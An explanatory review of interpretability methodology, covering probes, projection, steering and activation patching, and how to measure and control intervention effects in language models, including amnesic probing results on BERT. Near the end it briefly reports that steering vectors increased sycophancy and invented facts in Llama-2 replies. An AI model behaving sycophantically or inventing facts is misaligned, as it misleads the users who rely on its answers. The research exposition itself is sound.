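# Controls and effect sizes for testing whether a neural network uses a property that can be decoded from it

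## What does it mean for a network to use a property that a probe can decode?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a sequence of layers, and between the layers it holds intermediate results as long lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers have found that they can predict many properties from these numbers in a language model, such as whether a word is a noun, whether the subject of a sentence is plural, or whether the person typing is an expert. But the network may not use those properties to produce its output. To test whether it uses one, researchers remove or change the property inside the running network and measure what happens to the output. Almost any interference with a network changes its output, so how strong this evidence is depends on how researchers measure the change and what they compare it with.

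### Activations, directions and probes

The numbers that a network computes on a given input are its activations. In a language model each token (a word or a piece of a word) has a vector of activations h at each layer, with thousands of entries in large models. Most current language models are transformers, and in a transformer a layer does not overwrite this vector but adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give a formula for the step that amounts to

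h(next) = h + A(h) + M(h + A(h)).

A is the attention module, which carries information from one token to another, and M is a small network that transforms each token's vector separately. The running total is called the residual stream, and at any depth it equals the token's initial vector plus everything that earlier components have added (the formula leaves out some rescaling).

A direction in this space is a vector u of length one. The dot product h·u, the sum of the products of matching entries, measures how far h extends along u. Several directions span a subspace. Researchers work with directions because a single entry of h often responds to several unrelated things, and because the residual stream has no preferred set of axes. The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that a property corresponds to a direction. Barez and colleagues regard it as a useful approximation that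 holds in some settings, since researchers have also found properties that networks encode nonlinearly.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe, which should return determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun when given the activations for "The cat meows for dinner". For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes w·h + b, where h is the activation vector and the weights w and offset b are learned, and returns yes when the sum is positive. Dividing w by its length gives a direction that an intervention can remove or add. A property is decodable if the probe beats chance on inputs that were not in its training data. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that the probe's score depends on the choice of probe and labelled data as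 well as on the network.

### Why decodable information may be idle

A toy network has a residual stream h with two entries and continues a phrase with "is" or "are". The first entry is +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. The second is +1 if the subject is an animal and −1 if it is not, so "the cats" gives h = (1, 1) and "the cup" gives h = (−1, −1). The task doesn't require the second entry, which is there because words for animals start out with different vectors from words for crockery and the difference persists. The last layer computes the logit (raw score) of "are" minus the logit of "is" as four times the first entry. A probe can decode "animal" from the second entry without error, but no layer uses that entry, so changing it to any value leaves the output the same.

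Unused features are likely to remain decodable because each layer adds to the residual stream. A feature written by an early layer therefore stays readable in later layers even when nothing uses it, as Okamoto and Sarti (2026) point out in *Encoded Early, Used Late*. More generally, according to *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), the word vectors of language models such as BERT contain the same amount of information about a linguistic property as the original sentence. If that is right, finding the information in the network is no more surprising than finding it in the text. A successful linear probe also shows that the information is easy to extract, but it doesn't show that the network extracts it.

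Neuroscientists encountered the same gap between decoding and use earlier. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from large parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people sorted the objects.

### Three interventions

**Projection** removes a direction. For a unit vector u,

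h′ = h − (h·u)u.

The term (h·u)u is the part of h that lies along u. After the subtraction, h′·u is zero for every input, so a probe that reads only u gives the same output for every input. In the toy network, projecting out u = (1, 0) turns (1, 1) into (0, 1). The score difference falls from 4 to 0, and "is" and "are" become equally probable. Projecting out (0, 1) instead leaves the difference at 4.

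Many properties take up more than one direction, either because they have more than two values or because a fresh probe can still find them after the first removal. For k unit vectors at right angles to each other the formula becomes

h′ = h − (h·u₁)u₁ − (h·u₂)u₂ − … − (h·uₖ)uₖ.

The directions need to be at right angles, because subtracting along overlapping directions would remove their shared part twice. Amnesic probing, an influential early test of use in language models, removes properties in this way. Setting the activation to zero along these directions is somewhat arbitrary, because later components may depend on its usual level. For knocking out whole components, Davies and Khakzar consider it sounder to replace the activation with its average over a reference set of inputs.

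**Steering** adds a direction:

h′ = h + cv.

The vector v may come from a probe's weights, and the number c sets the dose. Adding 2·(1, 0) to the vector for "the cup" gives (1, −1), and the toy network now continues with "are". The value of c is hard to interpret on its own because activation vectors are much longer at some layers than at others. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) therefore also gives its doses as fractions of the median length of the residual vector at that layer.

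In **activation patching**, the researcher runs the network on a source input, stores an activation, and substitutes it for the corresponding one while the network processes a target input, so that h′(target) = h(source). Davies and Khakzar give the example of a circuit (a group of components that work together) that continues repeated names. The next token should be "ley" after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" and "id" after "Thus, the argument must be val". If the circuit works as researchers think, patching its output from the first text into the second should make the network predict "ley" there. Unlike a steering vector, the patch comes from the network's own computation. It also carries over any other differences between the two inputs at that location, so the inputs should differ as little as possible apart from the property under test.

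Projection tests necessity, or whether the output fails without the property. Steering and patching test sufficiency, or whether changing the property is enough to change the output in the predicted way while the input stays the same. Patching from a corrupted input into an intact run also tests necessity. The two kinds of test can give different answers. For example, a network with a backup copy of the subject's number may still get the verb right after losing one copy, even though steering that copy strongly enough would change "are" to "is".

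Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) tested both necessity and sufficiency in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, where predicting a closing bracket requires finding the most recent unmatched opening bracket. A probe could decode the nesting depth, with a correlation of 0.67 between its predictions and the true depth, but projecting out the depth directions did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the single attention link from the current position to the matching opener lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for a randomly chosen link, so the link to the opener was necessary. To test sufficiency, they changed an opening bracket so that the network failed, then patched in activations from the intact run. Patching restored none of the lost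 accuracy before the second layer's attention and all of it afterward. The paper acknowledges that full recovery is guaranteed once the correct vector is back in place after the last attention step, because the rest of the computation must then reproduce the correct answer. The experiment does show the step at which recovery becomes possible.

An appendix to the same paper complicates the conclusion that the network doesn't use depth and distance. When the researchers removed the probe's directions from the vectors used to compute attention weights, attention to the right bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89 from its normal level of about 0.98. So the network probably does use this geometry to determine where it attends. The probes had been reading the output of the final block, and removing the directions there can't affect attention that has already been computed. Because a projection tests only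 the computation downstream of it, a finding that a property is unused applies only to that part of the network.

Okamoto and Sarti found a similar split in Llama-3.3-70B. They had the model play both speakers in 28 research-planning dialogues, using personas that ranged from a high-school student to a professor and never mentioned their credentials. A probe on the activations just before the model's reply identified the partner's level with 79 per cent accuracy at layer 8 of 80 (chance is 25 per cent), but accuracy fell to near chance by layer 40. They then took pairs of dialogues that differed only in one participant's expertise and added the difference between their activations, which at full strength amounts to a patch. They measured how far this moved the output of a probe at the last layer, on a scale where 0 is no movement and 1 is the full distance to the source dialogue. The effect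 was 0.01 at layer 8 and 0.86 at layer 36.

The near-zero value is the more informative of the two, because a patch at the readout layer scores 1 by construction, so some of the rise must come from the patch having fewer layers left to pass through. The null result at layer 8 may also have another explanation, since the activations came from one token position and later layers could still pick up the partner's style from the earlier text. The behavioural check is consistent with the scores, as late patches changed about a third of the five most likely next tokens and patches at layer 8 changed hardly any. The experiment used one model and a small corpus written by a version of the same model, and the paper presents it as an initial demonstration.

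### Effects, and why a bare difference proves little

An effect is a difference between two runs of the same network on the same inputs, one left alone and one with the intervention:

E = M(normal run) − M(altered run),

where M is some measure of the output. With the score difference as M, removing the subject's number from the toy network on "the cats" has an effect of 4, and removing "animal" has an effect of 0.

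The toy network is misleading in that its directions are perfectly separate and nothing else in it can break. In a real network, every layer depends on activations staying roughly within the range that occurred in training, so an arbitrary push or cut can degrade the output without affecting the property of interest. Hu and colleagues describe a similar problem in zebra finches. Suddenly silencing a certain song region disrupts singing at once, but birds recover from the deficits caused by permanent damage to the same region. The immediate failure came from the shock to downstream circuits, and a researcher who saw only that failure would have overestimated the region's role in singing.

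We can treat a measured effect as the sum of a generic part, which any comparable disturbance would have produced, and a specific part due to the property. A single number cannot separate them. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) examines whether a language model's explanation of its decision draws on the activations behind that decision, and reports that the generic part of a patching effect can be much larger than the specific part. A cue in the input changed the decisions of the three models in its main analysis, and information related to the cue could be recovered from their activations, but no estimate of sensitivity to the cue's content survived its control. To isolate the specific part, researchers can run control interventions and subtract their mean effect from the effect of the tested intervention. The difference, called the excess effect, depends on the choice of controls.

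### A ladder of claims

"The network uses the property" can mean several things of different strength. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, arranges them as a ladder, which for the subject's number in a real language model would look like this:

1. Correlation: some activation varies with the number of the subject.
2. Decodability: a probe predicts the number on new sentences.
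3. Intervention effect: removing or changing the encoding alters the output, and does so by more than matched controls.
4. Specific causal contribution: the damage falls on choosing the verb form, with little or none on tasks for which the number is irrelevant.
5. Mechanistic role: researchers can say which operation the encoding takes part in, and how.

The last rung is harder to reach than it looks, because several mechanisms can produce the same effect. For example, removing a direction would disrupt verb agreement whether the direction stored the subject's number or helped attention find the subject. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the supposed operation in advance and using it to predict where and when the effect should appear, which later quantities should change, and which should stay the same.

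The rungs are ordered by strength, but a result can meet a higher rung without meeting the lower ones. In the dialogue experiment, the layers where patches moved the readout had little decodable signal. Causal use means that the output depends on the network's encoding of the property in its ordinary computation. The third rung is too low to establish this, because a steering vector can force an output through a computation that the network never performs on its own.

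### Representation in philosophy

Representing something takes more than carrying information about it, in the philosopher Fred Dretske's sense of information. In his sense, a state can carry the information that there is a fire only if there is one, so a state that represented purely by carrying information could never be wrong, and representations can be. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a philosophical tradition that explains representation in terms of carrying information, as smoke carries information about fire. On such a view, a successful probe would come close to settling whether a network represents a property.

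Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for activations to represent a property: they carry information about it, the system uses that information to perform its task, and they can misrepresent the property. A successful probe establishes the first. Testing the second requires an intervention that removes the information while leaving other information alone, after which the output must get worse "in an expected way". In an example Harding takes from a referee, a model gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If removing information about number changes these to 50 and 50, that is evidence that the model uses it. If the model instead gives "was" 99 per cent and "were" 1 per cent, the output has got worse but the model still distinguishes singular from plural. The test for the third criterion is to correct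 a suspected misrepresentation. Suppose a model rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and the suspected reason is that it encodes "waltzes" as a verb. Pushing the encoding towards "noun" should then raise the probability of "grammatical".

*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain success and failure. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) supports the use condition, holding that a representation's function depends partly on the downstream systems that consume it. Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as strict conditions.

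Removal experiments help test the use criterion, and steering or patching towards the true value can help test for misrepresentation. In Harding's version of the removal test, the intervention must lower the certainty of every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for the way later layers read the property, while leaving the predictions of probes for all other properties approximately unchanged. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) calls these requirements completeness and selectivity. No experiment can check every probe or every other property, so Harding treats the definition as an ideal, and experiments that come closer to it give stronger support to a claim of use.

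## Should the effect be measured in logits, probability or accuracy?

In Harding's example of "is" and "was", the conclusion depends on the measure. The probability of "is" falls sharply in both altered models, so a researcher who recorded only that would conclude that both had stopped using the subject's number. Only comparing singular with plural forms distinguishes the two models. Researchers have not settled on one measure. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes probability differences, logit differences and KL divergence as options for testing whether part of a network reproduces the behaviour of the whole.

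### The measures and a worked example

A language model ends by computing a logit z for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)),

where the sum runs over all tokens j. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit has no natural zero and only differences between logits matter.

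Suppose for now that there are only two possible answers, the right answer r and a named alternative a. An intervention lowers z(r) − z(a) by 2. The table shows how this changes each measure on two inputs, where the probability of the right answer starts at 0.60 and 0.99 respectively. Logarithms are natural, and in the last row p is the distribution in the normal run and q is the distribution in the altered run.

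| Measure | Formula | Starting at 0.60 | Starting at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | z(r) − z(a) | 0.41 → −1.59 | 4.60 → 2.60 |
| Probability | p(r) | 0.60 → 0.17 | 0.99 → 0.93 |
| Log-probability | ln p(r) | −0.51 → −1.78 | −0.01 → −0.07 |
| Log-odds | ln[p(r) / (1 − p(r))] | 0.41 → −1.59 | 4.60 → 2.60 |
| Accuracy | share of inputs on which z(r) is the largest logit | right → wrong | right → right |
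| KL divergence | Σ p(i) ln[p(i) / q(i)] | 0 → 0.47 | 0 → 0.04 |

The logit difference equals ln p(r) − ln p(a), the log of how many times likelier the network makes r than a. A fall of 2 divides that ratio by about 7.4 wherever it starts. The log-odds equal the logit difference here only because there are two answers. The other measures depend heavily on the starting point. For example, the probability falls by 43 percentage points on the first input and by 6 on the second. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) make the same point in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, where a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

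Researchers usually rescale the effect of a patch. They call the run that supplies the activations the clean run, and the run that receives them, as it was before the patch, the corrupted run. The normalised patching effect is

(M(patched) − M(corrupted)) / (M(clean) − M(corrupted)).

The normalised effect, (patched − corrupted)/(clean − corrupted), is 0 if the patch restores nothing and 1 if it restores everything. If the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" is 4 after the clean prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", −4 after the corrupted prompt "The Colosseum is in" and 2 after the patch, the normalised effect is 6/8, or 0.75. KL divergence from the clean run is zero in the clean run itself, so for KL the formula reduces to 1 − KL(patched)/KL(corrupted). *MechRL* (2026) scores partial networks this way, with the KL divergence when every connection is cut in place of KL(corrupted). With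 any measure, the ratio becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted runs give nearly the same value, because the denominator is then close to zero.

### Floors and ceilings

On the second input in the table, accuracy did not change, although the odds of the right answer fell by a factor of more than seven. This is a ceiling effect, in which the network performs so well that moderate damage doesn't lower its accuracy. A floor effect can also hide a real effect, because performance is already so poor that the measure cannot fall further.

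*When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) gives a condition under which accuracy cannot change. If no logit moves by more than D, the top answer stays the same whenever its lead over the runner-up is greater than 2D, because at worst its logit falls by D and the runner-up's rises by D. In the example, the fall of 2 could come from one logit dropping by 1 and the other rising by 1, which would change the top answer if its lead was 0.41 but not if it was 4.60.

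Accuracy and probability have a floor and a ceiling. Log-probability has no floor, but it approaches a ceiling of zero as the probability approaches one. Logit difference and log-odds are unbounded in both directions. Huang ranked attention heads by log-probability because it still varied on one task where accuracy was 0.0 per cent and on another where accuracy was 99.5 per cent.

Accuracy can also mislead when many components each contribute a little. All of them may look unimportant because none is enough to change the answer alone, or one may happen to push the score over the threshold and appear responsible for the whole effect. Heimersheim and Nanda give an example in which the choice of measure could change which layer a researcher identifies as important, using GPT-2 medium and the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The right answer's rank jumps around layer 15, as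 its logit overtakes the last competitors. Its probability jumps around layer 17, where the logit difference rises only modestly, and its log-probability flattens after that.

### The case for logit difference

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares several measures on the same patching experiments, and the current advice to prefer logit difference comes from that comparison.

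Meng and colleagues proposed in 2022 that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly at the last token of the subject, such as the end of "Eiffel Tower". To examine this, Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of prompts, replaced the subject of one prompt with the subject of the other, and restored the outputs of the model's MLP modules (the small networks called M in the formula for a layer), five neighbouring layers at a time. They then added up the effects at the last subject token over all layers and divided the total by that for the subject's middle tokens. The ratio was 4.33 by probability and 1.22 by logit difference. When they corrupted the subject with random noise instead of replacing it, the ratio was 1.74 by probability and 0.77 by logit difference, so which position had the larger effect depended on the measure.

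The curve that relates logits to probability could explain much of this. Suppose there are two possible answers and the corrupted run has a logit difference of −4, or a probability of 0.02. A patch that adds 2 to the logit difference raises the probability to 0.12, and a patch that adds 4 raises it to 0.50. The second patch's effect is twice as large in logits but almost five times as large in probability. We can't tell from Zhang and Nanda's comparison which ratio is right, because nobody has independently established where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact, but the comparison does mean that a claim about location based on probability alone needs checking.

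Their other experiment gave a clearer result. GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found two attention heads that work against this answer, numbered 10.7 and 11.10 by layer and head. Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", restored each head's original output in turn, and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average over heads. They detected both heads when they measured the effect in logit difference or KL divergence, but missed 11.10 when they used probability.

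Zhang and Nanda missed head 11.10 when they measured probability because of a floor effect. After the change of name, the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. A head had to lower it by about 0.027 to count as detected, and head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022. In a follow-up, they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, which cut the original answer's probability to 0.0005. They then detected neither head using probability but still detected both using logit difference.

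There are also two general arguments for using logit difference. First, it cancels out anything that affects both answers equally. A head that raises the logits of all names equally helps the model produce a name but doesn't help it choose between John and Mary, and subtracting one logit from the other removes that head's contribution. Second, the logits are roughly a linear function of the residual stream (again ignoring some rescaling), and so of what each component adds to it. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain, a component that always subtracts 1 from the logit of any repeated name adds 1 to the difference in favour of "Mary", whatever the other components do. Its effect on the probability, however, depends on the baseline.

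*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) extends the measure from two tokens to two classes by averaging the difference between the logits of positive and negative words. It also reports how often the difference changes sign. This helps readers interpret the average, because a mean fall of 2 could come from every prompt falling by 2 or from one prompt in ten falling by 20.

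### What a logit difference leaves out

The worked example allowed only two answers, but real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens, and the logit difference between two answers doesn't reflect changes to the other tokens' logits. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 4, the named alternative 0 and a third token 1. The right answer then has a probability of 0.94 if we ignore all other tokens. If an intervention raises the third token's logit to 6, the network gives that token as its answer and the probability of the right answer drops to 0.12, but the logit difference between the right answer and the named alternative is still 4.

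Researchers have tried several ways of choosing the alternative to reduce this risk. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) takes the strongest competitor in the normal run and keeps it fixed during the intervention, so that the measure has no kink where the strongest competitor changes. This still misses a token that becomes strong only after the intervention. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) subtracts the mean logit of nine alternative confidence levels, and separately counts how often the top token changes. That count would detect the takeover in the example. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) compares the right answer with the two most probable wrong ones, and also measures the gap between the probability of the right answer and that of the model's actual prediction.

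A logit difference can also rise when a patch only damages the network. Suppose the difference is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run, and a patch does so much damage that both names get the same logit. The difference rises to 0 and the normalised effect is 4/8, or 0.5, so the patch appears to restore half the performance although it restored nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this because a corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a much higher logit than the right one, so indiscriminate damage tends to lower the wrong answer's logit most. They advise looking at the two logits or log-probabilities separately.

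Removal experiments have the same problem in reverse. If an intervention removes only information about the subject's number, the network should give "is" and "are" equal probability, but it might also do so if the intervention has damaged it more generally. In Harding's 50:50 case, the two verbs still share all the probability, which favours the explanation that only the number information was lost. General damage would be more likely if much of the probability had moved to unrelated words.

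The logit difference of the intact network is not an upper limit either. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced an algorithm that deletes a network's connections one at a time while trying to preserve a behaviour. When an early version was applied to the John-and-Mary task, the logit difference of the remaining network ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 during a single run, compared with 3.55 for the circuit that earlier researchers had identified. A partial network can score too high because it lacks the heads that work against the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that researchers could then find half of the helpful components, leave out all the harmful ones, and appear to have explained everything. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) reports normalised values above 100 per cent as overshoot instead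 of capping them, which at least keeps the problem visible.

Finally, some properties have no obvious pair of tokens to compare. For subject-verb agreement, the pair can be "is" and "are", but a model that registers the user's disapproval might apologise, argue or change the subject, and each of these responses can begin with many different words. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) studies steering models towards or away from refusing requests. Because a logit difference may miss part of a steering vector's effect, the study repeats the analysis with a measure of whether the whole output distribution has moved closer to that of the clean run or the corrupted run. The two measures gave similar results, which supports using the logit difference in that setting but doesn't show that it would be adequate for behaviours with more varied wording than refusal.

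### KL divergence and log-odds as alternatives

KL divergence compares the whole output distribution with the original one, so it needs neither a right answer nor an alternative. Conmy and colleagues favor it for this reason and because it can't be negative. It penalizes a partial network for any departure from the full network's output, even one that improves performance. They call it the least flawed of the measures they tried. On the John-and-Mary task, their algorithm recovered the known circuit better with KL divergence than with logit difference, but on a task of completing the documentation of a Python function, the task's own measure did better than KL divergence. Even with KL divergence, the algorithm recovered the heads that make the right answer less likely only when the threshold for deleting a connection was very low.

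KL's generality also makes it a poor guide to what changed. In Harding's example, the model that becomes indifferent between "is" and "are" has a KL divergence of 0.64 from the original. The model that moves its 99 per cent probability from "is" to "was" has a much larger divergence, because the probability of "is" has fallen almost to zero. The second model is therefore more damaged as measured by KL, even though it still distinguishes singular from plural.

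Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, gives a formula that explains which changes KL registers. For small changes,

KL ≈ ½ Σ p(i) (d(i) − d̄)²,

where d(i) is the change in token i's logit and d̄ is the average change weighted by probability. In other words, KL is about half the variance of the logit changes, with each token counted according to its probability. Suppose a model is evenly divided between "cup" and "glass" after "She poured the milk into the". Raising one logit by ε and lowering the other by ε gives a KL of about ε²/2. The same change to two very improbable words gives almost nothing. This is usually what researchers want, but it means that an intervention could greatly change the ordering of unlikely continuations without showing up.

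Xu's experiments are also evidence against using a cruder measure, the total distance the logits move. In ten models, he changed the last hidden state along the directions that have the least influence on the logits overall. These changes moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but altered the prediction several times as much, because those directions carry a large share of the difference between the model's leading candidates. KL doesn't indicate whether the new prediction is better or worse, so Xu also measured the change in the log-probability of the word that actually came next.

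Log-odds measure the effect on one answer without requiring the experimenter to name a competing answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, used them to study Llama-2 when it was told to answer truthfully without saying a particular word. For example, a prompt might forbid "California" and ask where the Golden Gate Bridge is. Forbidding the right answer lowers its odds by a factor of more than 1,000 on average, compared with forbidding a wrong one. The paper argues that neither probability nor log-probability works well at the extremes. Raising an answer's probability from 99 to 99.9999 per cent requires its logit to rise by 9.22, but the probability changes by less than one percentage point and the log-probability by 0.01.

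Log-odds avoid this because they follow the answer's logit exactly. Rewriting the formula gives

ln[p(r) / (1 − p(r))] = z(r) − ln Σ exp(z(j)),

where the sum now leaves out r. Adding c to z(r) has no effect on the sum, so the log-odds rise by exactly c. Every competitor appears in the sum, which means that log-odds also detect the third answer that logit difference missed: in the earlier example they fall from 2.69 to −2.00.

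A head that boosts every name raises the log-odds of "Mary" relative to all the words that aren't names, so it gets credit for choosing "Mary" even though it did nothing to rule out "John". Log-odds also depend on what counts as the right answer. The log-odds of "is" collapse in Harding's second model, but adding up the probabilities of all singular forms first would avoid this. Wang and colleagues do something similar on a small scale by counting upper- and lower-case versions of an answer together. They also found that effects in log-odds don't always add up. When they patched many components of Llama-2 at once, the joint effect was larger than the sum of the separate effects.

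### Does a steering effect follow the meaning or the letter?

All these measures are valid only if the tokens stand for the property under test. In multiple-choice questions the tokens are usually letters, so a change in the score for "C" could mean that the network now favours the answer labelled C or just the letter itself.

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, tested whether a steering vector carries an answer's meaning or its letter by keeping the vector fixed while changing the labels. In their main dataset, NormBank, the model judges whether a behaviour in a particular setting is taboo, normal or expected. They built the vector by taking pairs of cases with different correct labels and averaging the differences between their activations just before the answer. At this stage, A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then applied the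 same vector, at the same layer and dose, to held-out questions with the letters reassigned. If A now means expected, a vector that steers towards "expected" should raise A if it carries the meaning, but still raise C if it carries the letter.

In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the effect of steering mostly followed the answer letter rather than its meaning. The measure was the change in log-probability of the target option relative to the option the vector points away from, minus the average effect of random vectors of the same length. Under the original labels, where both explanations make the same prediction, the effect was 4.63. Under the five other assignments of letters to judgments, the effect was still between 3.00 and 4.13 on the original letters, but ranged from −0.97 to 2.18 on the intended meanings. For two of these five assignments, steering towards a judgment made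 the model less likely to choose it.

Gao and colleagues also replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3, and changed the order of the rows. The new labels weakened the effect but did not remove it. A vector that had favoured C tended to favour Z or 3, the labels in the same place in their sequences. In every model, a label's place in its sequence mattered more than its row on the page. Confusion about the new labels doesn't seem to explain the result, since a weaker form of the pattern remained on questions that the unsteered models answered correctly under all six assignments.

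Further tests showed where the letter effect came from. When the researchers computed the vector from activations at the end of the scenario, before the model had seen the answer options, the effect fell from 0.218 to 0.004, measured as a difference in probability. They also split the original vector into two parts, one along the directions in which small changes most affect the letters' relative scores, and the remainder. The first part made up only 15.4 per cent of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3 per cent of the effect, while the remainder kept 1.0 per cent.

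This result did not hold in every test. When labels and rows were varied together on NormBank, the effect in one of the four models, Qwen2.5-7B, followed the meaning more than the label. On a second dataset, about whether one sentence follows from another, the average effect followed the label more, but the effect in Qwen again followed the meaning more. On a third, about whether actions are good, acceptable or bad, the average effect followed the meaning under all five reassignments. A multiple-choice margin can therefore measure an effect on meaning, but a large margin under one set of labels doesn't establish that it does. Reassigning the labels while keeping the intervention fixed tests this directly.

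The study uses steering, but the same reasoning applies to ablation. If a researcher learns a direction from questions with fixed letters, removing it may lower the margin because the network has lost information about which letter to print. Using logit difference doesn't prevent this, and comparing against a random direction of the same length is unlikely to expose it, because a random direction will seldom line up with the directions that separate the letters.

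### Matching the measure to the claim

The logit difference between two words, such as "is" and "are", is the natural measure for a claim that the network uses a property to choose between them. The researcher should choose the alternative word before the intervention and report both log-probabilities separately, along with how often a third token becomes the top prediction. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures, since this takes little extra work once the model has run. They treat agreement between measures as stronger evidence than any single measure, and they trust logit difference most when the measures disagree.

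Log-odds fit better when there is a right answer but no single sensible competitor, provided that the researcher counts all acceptable forms of the answer together. Log-probability also works if the network isn't already close to certain. KL divergence suits claims that concern every token, such as the claim that part of the network reproduces the whole, or that an intervention doesn't change predictions on unrelated text. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), for example, uses KL divergence to test whether a partial network matches the full one, and accuracy and the right answer's probability to test whether the part is sufficient for the task.

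Accuracy is a suitable measure for claims that the network can no longer do the task, or that it still can. Heimersheim and Nanda consider discrete measures such as accuracy reasonable for confirming a hypothesis, where the question may be whether the model gets the answer right, but less suitable for finding out which components contribute. The normal run's accuracy should be reported with the result. If accuracy stays at 99 per cent, the network's confidence may still have fallen a lot. If accuracy was 0 per cent to begin with, it can't fall, so the lack of a drop gives no information about damage.

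Next-token measures are not enough to support claims about how a model behaves in conversation, because a model may become more likely to begin its reply with a certain word and still write much the same reply. Researchers have to let the model write freely and have a person or another language model score the text. Gao and colleagues did this for three published steering vectors in two Llama-2 models, with three language models scoring 918 replies using a fixed guide. Steering increased invented facts on both the multiple-choice and the free-text test. For refusal, the multiple-choice margin rose a great deal, but the judged replies showed no clear increase. For sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the margin fell slightly, by 0.48, while the judges' scores rose by 1.11.

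The two tests used different steering strengths, which may explain some of this disagreement. Even so, a researcher who relied on the margin would have reached the wrong conclusion about the replies for two of the three behaviours. Judges can also be wrong, so their scores need validation. Gao and colleagues had people score 180 of the replies without knowing which condition each came from, and found a correlation of 0.927 with the judges' scores.

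## What does removing random directions of equal dimension show?

The simplest control for removing a property from a network's activations is to remove the same number of random directions instead. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used this control to test which grammatical properties the language model BERT relies on to predict words. The control overturned the ranking suggested by the raw effects, but a later reproduction attempt got the opposite result for two of the properties.

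### How amnesic probing works

BERT turns each token into a vector with 768 entries, and a final word-prediction layer uses that vector to score every word in the vocabulary. Elazar and colleagues studied six properties of a word: its dependency label (its grammatical relation to another word, such as subject or object), its part of speech in a fine and a coarse version, the type of named entity it belongs to, and whether it starts or ends a phrase. For each property they followed the same steps:

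1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the vectors. Coarse part of speech has 12 classes, so the classifier has 12 weight vectors.
2. Project every activation vector onto the space at right angles to those weight vectors. This space is their nullspace, and in it the classifier can no longer tell the classes apart.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains and project again. Stop when a classifier comes within one percentage point of the accuracy of always guessing the most common class.
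4. Give the projected vectors to the word-prediction layer and measure how often it still predicts the right word.

The first three steps are an algorithm called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. Removing coarse part of speech took 22 rounds and eliminated 264 directions. Elazar and colleagues preferred INLP to adversarial training, which retrains the network to hide the property, because they wanted to study the original network. INLP removes only what a linear classifier can find, so nonlinear traces of the property may remain. Because the projection comes after the last transformer layer, the experiment tests only whether the word-prediction layer uses the property.

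For the control, they draw the same number of random vectors and build a projection from them in the same way. They then compare the accuracy after each removal. If removing the property lowers accuracy more than removing random directions does, they conclude that the removed directions were important for the task. Otherwise, they conclude that there is no evidence that the network uses the property.

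### The excess effect in Elazar and colleagues' results

In the first experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so its normal accuracy was high, at 94.12 per cent on the data for dependency labels and parts of speech and 94.00 per cent on the data for the other three properties. The table gives accuracies in per cent and differences in percentage points. Here, the excess effect is the accuracy after random removal minus the accuracy after INLP.

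| Property | Probe accuracy (most common class) | Directions | After INLP | After random removal | Raw drop | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 | 87.1 | 5.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 (13.2) | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 | 81.8 | 44.2 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 | 32.2 | 27.7 |
| Named-entity type | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 83.14 | 92.56 | 10.9 | 9.4 |
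| Phrase start | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Phrase end | 83.1 (58.5) | 22 | 94.32 | 93.86 | −0.3 | −0.5 |

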